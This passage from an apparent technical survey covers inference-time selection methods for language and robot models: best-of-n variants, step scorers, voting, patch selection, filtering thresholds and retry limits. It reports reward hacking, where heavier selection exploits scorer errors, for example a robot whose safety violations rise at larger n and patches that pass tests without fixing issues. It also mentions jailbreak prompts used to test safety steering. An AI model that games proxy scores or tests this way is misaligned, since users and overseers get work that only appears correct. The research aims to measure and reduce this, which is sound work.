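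A proof also shows that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than the top-group rule in win rate. The top-group rule uses only the order of the scores, while InferenceTimePessimism uses their sizes, so stretching the scale at the top changes InferenceTimePessimism's choices even when the ranking stays the same.

### What each rule still needs tuned

| Rule | Main setting | Other requirements |
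|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n$ | None |
| Soft best-of-n | Temperature $T$ | Enough samples for that temperature |
| Best-of-Poisson | Average sample count, through $\mu$ | None |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Several trained scorers |
| Caution | Penalty weight $\lambda$ | A predictor trained on ordinary outputs |
| QAlign | Temperature $T$ | A model that can continue a partial output |
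| InferenceTimePessimism | $\beta$ | A known maximum score |
| Random choice from the top group | $M$ | None |

The theory gives ideal values for $\beta$ and $M$, but they depend on the scorer's error and the base model's coverage, which a developer rarely knows. The developer therefore has to try several values and judge the selected outputs by something other than the proxy score, as when choosing $n$. HedgeTune automates this search for the first three rules but still needs the true scores. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble requires no penalty weight, though Coste and colleagues warn that it can be too conservative.

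Faria and Smith set QAlign's temperature without true scores. They used 128 GSM8K training samples to find a value at which the chain accepted about half of its revisions, then kept that value for every test. That acceptance rate keeps the chain moving, but it doesn't show that the target distribution favors good outputs.

One setting may also not suit every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the rule for each prompt according to how the candidates' scores are spread near the maximum. It uses weights close to the exponential ones of soft best-of-n when high scores are rare, and moves towards the linear weights of InferenceTimePessimism when many candidates score near the maximum. It reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences for a range of models and scorers. But the adjustment uses only proxy scores, and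 a cluster of near-perfect scores can come from many good answers or from a fault in the scorer that gives many bad answers high scores.

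## Scoring reasoning steps, partial outputs and actions

All the selection rules above start from a finished output with a single score. But a scorer can judge a mathematical solution one step at a time, and a program can run a software patch against tests. A reward model can also score an unfinished answer, or a movement that a robot has not yet made.

### Scoring each step of a solution

An outcome scorer reads a whole solution and estimates the probability that its final answer is right. A process reward model, or step scorer, estimates the probability that each step is correct. Ranking requires one number per solution, so a program has to combine the step scores, usually by taking their product or minimum.

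If $s_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct:

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t$$

The minimum instead rates a solution by its weakest step. The two rules can disagree completely:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four steps at 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
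| B | Three steps at 0.99, one at 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| C | Twelve steps at 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The product ranks B first and C last, and the minimum does the reverse. C scores low under the product because it has twelve steps. This penalty is correct if each step carries a 5% risk of error, but the product also favors solutions that leave steps out. The minimum depends much less on length, but it uses only the lowest step score.

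Outcome scorers came first. Karl Cobbe and colleagues trained them in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) and found that accuracy eventually fell as the number of samples grew. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on solutions with the faulty steps marked, which improved accuracy on mathematical tests. Marking steps by hand is slow, so later methods such as Math-Shepherd (2024) automate it by sampling several continuations from a step and checking how many reach the known answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these labels count a faulty step as good if it happens to lead to the right answer.

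A step scorer can also guide a solution while the model is writing it. In diverse verifier tree search, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, the program divides its candidates into separate groups. Within each group, it samples several possible next steps, extends each by a few more steps to see where it leads, and keeps the one with the highest score. Because candidates are compared only within their own group, one early scoring error can't eliminate every alternative.

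### Majority voting

Many mathematical problems have a short final answer, which allows a method that needs no scorer. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples $n$ solutions and returns the most common final answer. The idea is that correct solutions may differ in their reasoning but tend to agree on the result. A weighted vote combines this with a scorer by adding up the scores $v(y_i)$ of all solutions that reach the same answer $a$:

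$$a^\star = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(y_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Suppose nine solutions to one problem reach three different answers.

| Final answer | Solutions | Average score | Sum of scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting returns 42, the weighted vote returns 36 and best-of-n returns 40.

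The weighted vote needs scores with a meaningful zero, such as probabilities. Scores from a reward model trained on comparisons don't have one. Adding 5 to every score in the table would leave the best-of-n choice unchanged, but the sums for 42 and 36 would become 26.5 and 17.4, so the weighted vote would switch to the most common answer.

With many samples, the weighted vote picks the answer with the highest product of two numbers: how often the model produces it and the average score of the solutions that reach it. A single overrated solution then hardly matters, unlike in best-of-n, which suffers when incorrect solutions have the wider spread of scores, as Yano and colleagues often found. But if 20% of samples reach the right answer and 30% reach the same wrong one, the weighted vote picks the right answer only if its solutions score on average more than 1.5 times as high, and drawing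 more samples does not change that.

A good scorer can still do better than majority voting. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) compares the two on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The company's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% with a learned scoring model and the compute of 256 independent samples. Accuracy kept improving beyond the limit of majority voting. Anthropic did not offer this method in the released product.

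### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Most tests of these methods check only the final answer. Wang and colleagues had people read the solutions step by step and found that many right answers came from faulty reasoning. They call these solutions false positives and list four kinds of fault: skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. In one solution, the model assumed the values of a function at three points. In another, it calculated $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$ as about 3.32, when it is about 3.85.

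The researchers tested general Llama models and Qwen models specialized for mathematics on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy rose with more samples whether they counted right answers or fully correct solutions, but neither outcome scorers nor step-by-step search closed the gap between the two counts. The share of right answers that came with faulty solutions was larger on harder problems and for the general models. On problems from the AIME, an American competition, that share was smaller for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters than for a Llama model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

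Faulty solutions that reach the right answer also inflate coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that coverage was far above best-of-n accuracy when they checked only final answers, but the difference shrank when people also checked the reasoning. Some correct answers that a reranker seems to miss are therefore lucky, and a good scorer should reject them.

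A correct answer reached through faulty steps is acceptable to someone who needs only a number, but not to a student who wants to learn the method or a developer who plans to train a model on the solutions. As automatic checkers, GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at finding the faulty steps, though the study did not include newer models that write long chains of reasoning. A formal proof in a language such as Lean avoids the problem because a program checks every step, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

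### Choosing among coding attempts

Unlike ordinary text, code can be checked by running it. The main public test of the selection methods below is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A model writes a patch for each issue, and hidden tests check whether the patch resolves it. A selector can't use the hidden tests, but it can run the project's existing tests.

Anthropic has published scores with this kind of selection for several models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newsletter article *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* reports 70.3%. The Claude 4 models followed in May 2025. According to the fine print quoted in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), the higher of their two published scores came from sampling several attempts and "selecting the single best via an internal scoring model." BestHub's *Claude 4 and Claude Code Released*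 lists the higher scores as 79.4% for Opus 4 and 80.2% for Sonnet 4.

The clearest account is in the announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic describes three steps:

1. Sample several attempts in parallel.
2. Discard every patch that breaks the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work.
3. Use an internal scoring model to choose the best of the remaining patches.

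This raised the score from 77.2% to 82.0%, removing about a fifth of the failures. Anthropic does not report the number of attempts or how it trained the scoring model, so the compute required for the gain is unknown.

The scoring model is necessary because a patch can pass every regression test without fixing the issue, as a patch that changes nothing would. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, tried the same combination in its own coding agent, discarding patches that failed regression tests and then using a language model to pick one. Single attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that agent resolved between 60.6% and 62.6% of the issues, well below Anthropic's 70.3% for the same model. But the agents differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of selection.

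Interconnects criticized the Claude 4 scores because users had no access to the set-up behind them. It also noted that the method would help users if they had access, because the scoring model chooses one patch without seeing the answers. A score that counts an issue as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds involves no such choice.

By 2026, single attempts had surpassed these results. Claude Mythos Preview resolved 93.9% of the issues, averaged over five trials, so selecting among several attempts can add little on this benchmark. For harder problems, developers have begun to train models for the whole process of trying and checking. A system built on the 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS in April 2026 works on competitive programming problems in 16 parallel threads, each with up to 16 rounds of writing, checking and revising, and uses 7.6 million tokens per problem. Its final answer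 is right as often as at least one of 16 attempts by the underlying model is, which is the best a perfect scorer could do by choosing among those attempts.

Passing the tests is itself a proxy for good code. For *Research Update* (2025), the AI evaluation organization METR gave a coding agent using Claude 3.7 18 issues from two large projects. The agent passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge without changes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed patches by models up to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, along with the original human patches. They would have rejected many that passed the hidden tests. A scoring model trained to predict test results would have the same weakness, and choosing among more attempts would not correct it.

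### Dropping weak candidates midway

Best-of-n finishes every candidate, including those that start badly. It also uses memory inefficiently. The GPU, the processor that runs the model, stores data for every token of every candidate, so $n$ can't exceed the number of full-length answers that fit in its memory. Most of that memory is empty at the start, when the answers are short.

Sun, Haider and colleagues, in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, presented in 2024 a method that uses this spare memory:

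1. Start far more candidates than the GPU could finish, for example 5,000.
2. Generate tokens until the memory is almost full.
3. Score every partial answer with the reward model.
4. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction $\alpha$ and free their memory.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all remaining answers are complete, then return the one with the highest final score.

Suppose a GPU can hold 120 answers of 1,024 tokens, and $\alpha$ is one half. If we ignore the prompt, the same memory holds 3,840 answers of 32 tokens. Each cut halves the number of candidates, so the rest can double in length before the memory is full again. After five cuts, 120 answers remain, and these reach full length. The process generates about 430,000 tokens, 3.5 times as many as best-of-120. Best-of-3,840 would generate 3.9 million. The first cut comes after only 32 tokens, or about two dozen words.

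In the experiments, a single GPU held 120 full answers. With Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match in a similar time. The gain was smaller for the chat-tuned version of Llama 3, whose shorter answers filled the memory more slowly and led to fewer cuts. Part of the advantage may also come from software, since Sun and colleagues ran best-of-n on a standard open-source library but wrote their own efficient system for speculative rejection.

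They also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the selected answers with those of best-of-120, after selection with another scorer. The table gives the win rates.

| Base model | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

The method therefore did not simply reproduce best-of-3,840 at a lower price. It did worse for one model and much better for another.

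Stopping weak answers early works only if early scores predict final ones. Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers to one prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every answer whose early score was below that of the answer with the highest final score would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. However, nobody knows that cutoff in advance, and the best one varies from prompt to prompt.

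A partial score is misleading when the rest of the answer does not match its opening. An answer can begin with a warning against hacking and then explain how to do it, or begin with a clumsy restatement of a problem and then solve it. If the program cuts the second answer early, it never generates the solution. The first answer survives the early cuts, but a later score can still catch the mistake. Most reward models are also trained only on complete answers, so a fragment is unusual input for them. Sun and colleagues suggest training scorers to predict the final score from any point in the text, as a value function does in reinforcement learning.

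### Giving samples to the prompts that need them

Speculative rejection saves computation within one prompt, while *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) saves it across a batch by changing how many samples each prompt receives. The paper's simplest example divides 50 samples between two prompts. Each sample succeeds 95% of the time on the first prompt and 5% on the second. Giving each prompt 25 samples solves 1.72 prompts on average. Trying each prompt 10 times and then giving the other 30 samples to whichever is still unsolved raises the average to 1.87.

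Reward models give scores on a continuous scale, so there is no clear moment when a prompt is solved. AdaBoN estimates the value of further samples as follows:

1. Draw a small number $d$ of outputs for every prompt and score them.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the scores of each prompt, as an estimate of how its scores are distributed.
3. For each prompt, use the curve to estimate the expected best score after $j$ more samples.
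4. Assign the remaining samples one at a time, always to the prompt where the next one adds most.
5. Generate those samples and return the highest-scoring output for each prompt.

If $m_i$ is the best score so far for prompt $i$, the quantity in step 3 is

$$V_i(j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(m_i, Z_1, \dots, Z_j)\big]$$

where the $Z$ values are random draws from the fitted curve. Drawing them costs almost nothing, because the language model doesn't run. Raman and colleagues prove that each additional sample adds no more than the one before, so assigning samples one by one gives the best possible division if the curves are accurate. The language model generates in only two batches, which keeps the delay short.

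A simple example shows the gain from dividing samples unevenly between prompts. Suppose two prompts have normally distributed scores, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2, and share 32 samples. Taking 16 samples for each prompt and keeping the best raises the two scores by a combined 2.12 points on average. The best split, 25 samples for the first prompt and 7 for the second, raises them by 2.24. An equal split would need about 20 samples per prompt, a quarter more, to match that.

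The measured saving is similar. Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language model and reward model on 50 batches of prompts from three public datasets. AdaBoN consistently beat an equal split of the same number of samples, with win rates as high as 70% on some batches. It also remained competitive with equal splits that had 20% more samples, which amounts to saving about one sample in six. For most combinations, the advantage grew with the number of prompts in the batch.

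All of these results use the proxy reward. AdaBoN draws more samples for prompts whose scores vary widely, even when the variation comes from errors in the scorer. Heavier selection does the most harm on prompts where such errors cause the variation. The method also assumes that a one-point gain is worth the same on every prompt, but training a reward model on comparisons between responses to the same prompt does not guarantee this.

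### Choosing robot actions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as putting an apple on a plate, and produces movements for a robot. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) applies best-of-n to one such model, $\pi_{0.5}$, in simulation. The model proposes $n$ short sequences of movements. A scorer simulates the first five control steps of each and weights task progress and safety equally. Safety includes keeping clear of obstacles and human hands. The robot carries out the five steps with the highest score, then the process repeats. An episode lasts up to 200 control steps, so the scorer chooses up to 40 times.

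The researchers knew the correct scores, because the scorer could use the same simulator as the robot. They introduced three kinds of error into the scorer alone. One added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters along each axis, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The table shows the results for 60 test cases with ten episodes each. Safe completion means the robot finished the task without breaking any constraint.

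| Scorer | $n$ | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors, average of the three kinds | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Without errors | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection helped even with a faulty scorer, achieving about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

On some tasks, the trend clearly reversed and results got worse at larger $n$. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, the safe completion rate on five difficult tasks near human hands fell from 82% at $n = 30$ to 70% at $n = 75$, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With noisy object positions, the robot successfully handed over a soda in 50% of episodes at $n = 5$ and 10% at $n = 75$. In a task with a banana, it always reached the goal, but violations rose from 40% at $n = 5$ to 80% at $n = 50$. The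 researchers selected these examples for their strong effect, and each single-task percentage comes from only ten episodes.

A safety filter based on the same scorer did not prevent this. The researchers took stored decisions from the runs with noisy positions, kept only the movements that the scorer predicted to be safe, and chose the one with the most progress. The number of chosen movements that broke a constraint rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates, because more candidates gave the scorer more chances to rate an unsafe movement as safe.

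Soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favors high scores, helped a little. These are the results at $n = 75$ with the best of the tested settings for each kind of error:

| Scorer error | Safe completion, best-of-n | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-n | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
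| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so the margin of error for safe completion is about 3 points either way. No single setting was best for every kind of error, and picking the best setting after seeing the results makes the gains look slightly larger than they are. Two of the soft results exceed the 49.8% that ordinary best-of-n reached with a perfect simulation. This may be chance, or it may be because the scorer looks only five steps ahead, which makes even its correct scores a proxy for finishing the task.

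The researchers also tried changing the weights of safety and progress to suit each kind of error. On the difficult tasks near human hands, combining new weights with soft selection removed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% at $n = 30$ to 86% at $n = 75$. Across all the cases held out from the fitting, however, the new weights made little difference when the arm responded too strongly, and worsened both safety and completion when it responded too weakly.

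## Filtering: accept, retry or refuse

Unlike best-of-n, a filter compares each output with a fixed standard and can withhold all of them. The basic loop is:

1. Draw one output from the base model.
2. Compute its score.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, release the output and stop.
4. Otherwise return to step 1, unless the program has already made $K$ attempts.
5. After $K$ failed attempts, use a fallback, such as a refusal or a handover to a person.

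With $K = 1$, a filter can only remove outputs. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), single attempts by a coding agent resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. When a language model judged each patch and blocked those it considered less than 50% likely to be correct, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the filter blocked 23% of the correct patches. The benchmark counts a withheld patch as a failure, just like a wrong one. In a real project, a wrong patch may do more damage than no patch, and the same filter could then be worth using. Iyengar's calculations favored no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more, since later attempts can make up for a correct patch that the filter rejects.

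### LaMDA: filter on safety, then rank on quality

*LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google chatbot model that combined a filter with a reranker. Crowdworkers rated replies for safety and for three aspects of quality: whether a reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and interesting. Google fine-tuned the language model to predict these ratings, so one network both wrote and scored the replies. To score a reply, the software added an attribute's name after it and read the model's probability for the desired rating. This took only a few extra tokens because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply.

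The program first dropped every candidate whose predicted safety was below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and returned the top one. A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 3.2, and one with 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 3.5. The second reply wins although it is less likely to make sense. Quality can be traded in this way, but no amount of it makes up for a safety score below the threshold.

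On test conversations that included attempts to provoke unsafe replies, raters judged 88% of the replies safe before these changes and 94.6% afterwards. The final version, which could also look up facts, reached 95.2%. Increasing the original model from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters had raised the share of safe replies only from 84.8% to 88%. The improvement can't be attributed to the filter alone, because Google also used the scores to select 800,000 turns of dialogue and fine-tuned the model on them.

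### Setting the threshold

LaMDA's scores were probabilities, so a threshold had a direct meaning. The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so a developer needs labeled outputs to choose a threshold. The simplest method is to have people mark a few hundred held-out outputs as acceptable or not, then count the misses and false alarms at each possible threshold.

The same labels can turn scores into probabilities. A common choice is to fit a curve

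$$P(\text{good} \mid r) = \sigma(\alpha r + \beta)$$

to the labeled outputs. If the fit gives $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = -1$, an output needs a score of at least 2.13 to have a 90% chance of being good. The mapping never changes the order of the scores, so it can't make a scorer better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

Some guard models, which classify prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe, produce a score that converts to a probability without a fitted curve. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained one that estimates how probable a text is under each label:

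$$s = \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

If half of all texts are unsafe, the probability that a text with score $s$ is unsafe is $\sigma(s)$, which is 88% at $s = 2$. If only 1% are unsafe, the probability is $\sigma(s + \log(0.01/0.99))$, which is 7% at the same score. If the likelihoods were exact, a threshold on $s$ would catch the most unsafe texts possible for any given rate of false alarms, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, but the model only estimates them. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the guard model Qwen3Guard.

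A single threshold can still mean different things for different prompts. In Iyengar's SWE-bench data, the average score of an issue's patches had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of them that were correct, so a high score was partly a sign of an easy issue. The scorer ranked a correct patch above a wrong one 75% of the time when both were for the same issue, and 79% of the time when they could be for different issues.

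Iyengar's forecasts include a separate offset for each issue. Subtracting such an offset from the scores removes arbitrary differences between prompts, but also the evidence that all the outputs for a prompt are poor. If every sample is bad, the least bad one still scores above the prompt's average. Rho and Lee's reject option avoids this problem by using labels to set the overall level of quality.

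A new base model can also require a new threshold. Iyengar compared the wrong answers that two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, gave to MATH-500 problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19. The larger model's answers had scored higher overall, whether right or wrong.

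### Guarantees from conformal methods

A threshold chosen on a small sample may let through more bad outputs than the sample suggests. Conformal methods allow for this by using ranks. Suppose a developer has 99 held-out bad outputs and releases a new output only if it scores above the fifth highest of them. A new bad output is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it passes only if it lands in the top five. Its chance of passing is therefore at most 5%. In general, with $N$ held-out bad outputs and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in place

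$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. This requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the scorer. A useless scorer gets the same guarantee, but the filter then rejects about 95% of good outputs too. A target of 5% needs at least 19 bad examples and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999, which are hard to collect when bad outputs are rare.

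The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new bad output could have come from the held-out set as easily as any other. A new base model, a change in what users ask, or an attacker who searches for outputs that pass can break this assumption. The 5% is an average over prompts, so misses can be much more common on some topics.

Retrying creates another problem because the guarantee covers only one draw. If ten bad outputs in a row each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The guarantee also limits the share of bad outputs that pass, not the share of released outputs that are bad.

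### The ceiling on retrying

Let each draw for a prompt be good with probability $p$. Good outputs pass the filter at rate $a$, and bad ones pass at rate $m$, the miss rate. The chance that a draw passes is

$$s = pa + (1-p)m$$

The program releases a good output on attempt $k$ if the first $k - 1$ draws fail and the next one is good and passes, which has probability $(1-s)^{k-1}pa$. Adding this up over $K$ attempts gives

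$$P(\text{release a good output}) = \frac{pa}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^K\right)$$

The factor in parentheses is the chance that the program releases anything at all. The share of released outputs that are good is therefore

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)m}$$

for any number of retries. Without a limit on attempts, the expected number of draws is $1/s$. The table uses a filter that passes every good output and 10% of bad ones.

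| | $p = 30\%$ | $p = 5\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of released outputs that are good | 81% | 34% |
| Expected draws without a limit | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| Good output released within five draws | 73% | 19% |
| Bad output released within five draws | 17% | 36% |
| Fallback after five draws | 10% | 46% |

On the harder prompt, the filter stops 90% of bad draws but still releases a bad output about twice as often as a good one. This happens because filtering multiplies the odds of a good output by $a/m$, here 10, which turns odds of 3 to 7 into 30 to 7, but odds of 1 to 19 into only 10 to 19. For 99% of releases to be good at $p = 5\%$, $a/m$ would have to be 1,881. A stricter threshold usually lowers both rates, and it raises the ceiling only if it reduces misses by a larger factor than correct acceptances.

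In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) define verifier gain as this ceiling minus the accuracy of a single draw, and use it to predict how much retrying will help. They tested the prediction on all 144 pairings of 12 models as solvers and judges, with up to ten attempts per problem. It matched the measured gains better at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because accuracy approaches the ceiling as attempts increase. Solvers gained least when they judged their own answers and most when the judge came from a different model family. In a broader comparison of 21 models as judges, strong solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a related model had written it.

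### The test on coding tasks

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed the ceiling in practice. The study filtered solutions to two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with their original unit tests, then used much more thorough tests to judge which solutions were correct. In one typical miss, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests did not catch the error because they contained only whole numbers.

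Among solutions that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, the share of passing solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so these models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct release a value of 1, each wrong release a value of $-C$, and no release a value of 0. They did not count the computation used. At $C = 4$, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When $C$ was high enough, the best limit was zero attempts.

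Extra attempts can do harm because prompts differ in difficulty, even though the ceiling for a single prompt doesn't change with $K$. Easy tasks pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a larger share of what passes is wrong. An appendix to the paper models this using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, with 58% of tasks easy (87% success per attempt) and the rest hard (13%). The modeled tests pass every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones.

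| Attempt | Chance of a correct release on this attempt | Chance of a wrong release | Share of releases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

Another attempt is worth making only if the chance of releasing a correct output is more than $C$ times the chance of releasing a wrong one. Equivalently, the share of correct outputs among those that pass must exceed $C/(1+C)$, which is 80% for $C = 4$. The program should stop after two attempts if $C = 1$ and after one if $C = 2$. If $C$ is above about 5, it should not try at all.

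These numbers come from short tasks, older models and tests written by people. The best limit on attempts also varied a good deal. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong releases rose slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate $C$ for any real application.

### What later work adds

Expert checks have since confirmed that solutions are less trustworthy when they pass only after many attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?*, a 2026 paper on mathematical reasoning, grouped problems by the number of attempts needed to get a passing solution and had experts recheck solutions that passed. The share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, and language models used as judges underestimated that share. In the paper's formula, the chance that a passing solution is wrong is $(1-p)m$ divided by the pass rate,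 where $p$ is the chance that an attempt is correct and $m$ is the miss rate, the chance that a wrong solution passes. If one attempt in 50 passes and the miss rate is 1%, about half of the passing solutions are wrong.

Iyengar found that the miss rate also depends on the base model. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from the weakest model and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong solutions are more plausible, so a larger share of them pass. This is consistent with the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing solutions that are wrong. That share is smaller for a strong model because it produces far fewer wrong solutions.

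False alarms are a bigger obstacle than the formula suggests. Stroebl and colleagues considered them less serious than misses because the program can keep drawing until a good output passes. That works if each good output has its own chance of passing. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that language models had written for agents' tasks, and found that 88% to 96% of false alarms came from programs that rejected every output for a task. On such a task $a$ is zero, and the loop runs to its limit however good the outputs are.

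Using more judges can raise the ceiling, but only if their errors differ. Iyengar compared one language-model judge with a majority vote of nine calls to a pool of eight judges. On GPQA, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The vote accepted 5% more wrong answers and only 3% more correct ones, and the average ceiling stayed at 72%.

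When many prompts share one budget, a program also has to decide which ones to retry. If each attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ and $k$ attempts are already planned, one more adds $p(1-p)^k$ to the chance of solving it. With nine planned, the tenth adds 3.9 percentage points at $p = 10\%$ but only 0.1 at $p = 50\%$ or $p = 0.1\%$. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) therefore recommends giving few attempts to prompts that are nearly hopeless. This raised the share of problems solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27% when the checker was reliable and a related model's past success rates guided the allocation. The gain persisted when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers, but it almost vanished when the checker accepted 5% of wrong ones. At a success rate of 1%, 83% of the answers released by such a checker would be wrong. Bae also found that most of the reward models tested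 on hard problems barely separated correct answers from wrong ones, so they would accept far more than 5% of wrong answers at any threshold that let most correct answers through.

### Threshold or maximum

A filter applies the same amount of selection however many retries it needs. If a share $s$ of outputs pass and the program retries without limit, each passing output becomes $1/s$ times as likely, and the KL divergence from the base model is $\log(1/s)$. At a pass rate of 37% this is 0.99 nats, about the same as best-of-6, even if the program needs 20 draws. So on any one prompt, more retries can't cause the decline in quality that over-optimization causes in best-of-n.

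A filter releases any output that scores above the threshold, so the expected quality is the average over all outputs that pass. With many samples, best-of-n returns outputs from the top of the score range. Best-of-n therefore gives better outputs if quality keeps rising with the score, but filtering is better if quality falls near the top.

In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) measured how the safety of responses varies with their reward scores. They took 500 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce harmful content, and drew 20 responses to each from a model that reasons about images and text. The guard model Llama Guard 3 scored the responses on a scale from −1 to 1, and GPT-4 judged whether they were safe. The share of safe responses rose steeply as scores approached 0, then levelled off near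 90%.

For that scorer, preferring a response with a score of 0.9 to one with 0.3 gains almost no safety. It is better to accept both and choose between them on quality, as LaMDA did. GPT-4 judged about one in ten responses above the threshold unsafe, and because of the plateau, raising the threshold or choosing the highest-scoring response would remove few of them. The experiment used one base model, and it grouped scores into six broad ranges, so it could have missed a change among the very highest scores.

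A scorer of code patches gave the opposite result in Iyengar's SWE-bench data, where choosing the highest-scoring patch beat every fixed threshold whenever there were at least two attempts. The scores still helped distinguish good patches from bad ones above the thresholds, and each issue had at most 16 attempts, too few for strong over-optimization. A program can also combine the two rules by taking the highest-scoring output and releasing it only if it reaches a threshold.

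### When almost nothing passes

Retrying is wasteful when the base model hardly ever produces an acceptable output. When Ghosal and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, they drew up to 20 candidates for the next step of a model's reasoning and kept the safest, but its average score stayed below the threshold.

Their alternative, SafeThink, changes the text the model continues from. A guard model scores each reasoning step, and when a score falls below the threshold, the program inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and samples the step again. Two samples were then enough to reach the threshold. In the formula, the inserted words raise $p$, which increases both the pass rate and the ceiling. Across five models, the average share of successful attacks fell from 44% to 5%, while accuracy on a test of mathematical reasoning with images stayed at about 63.5%.

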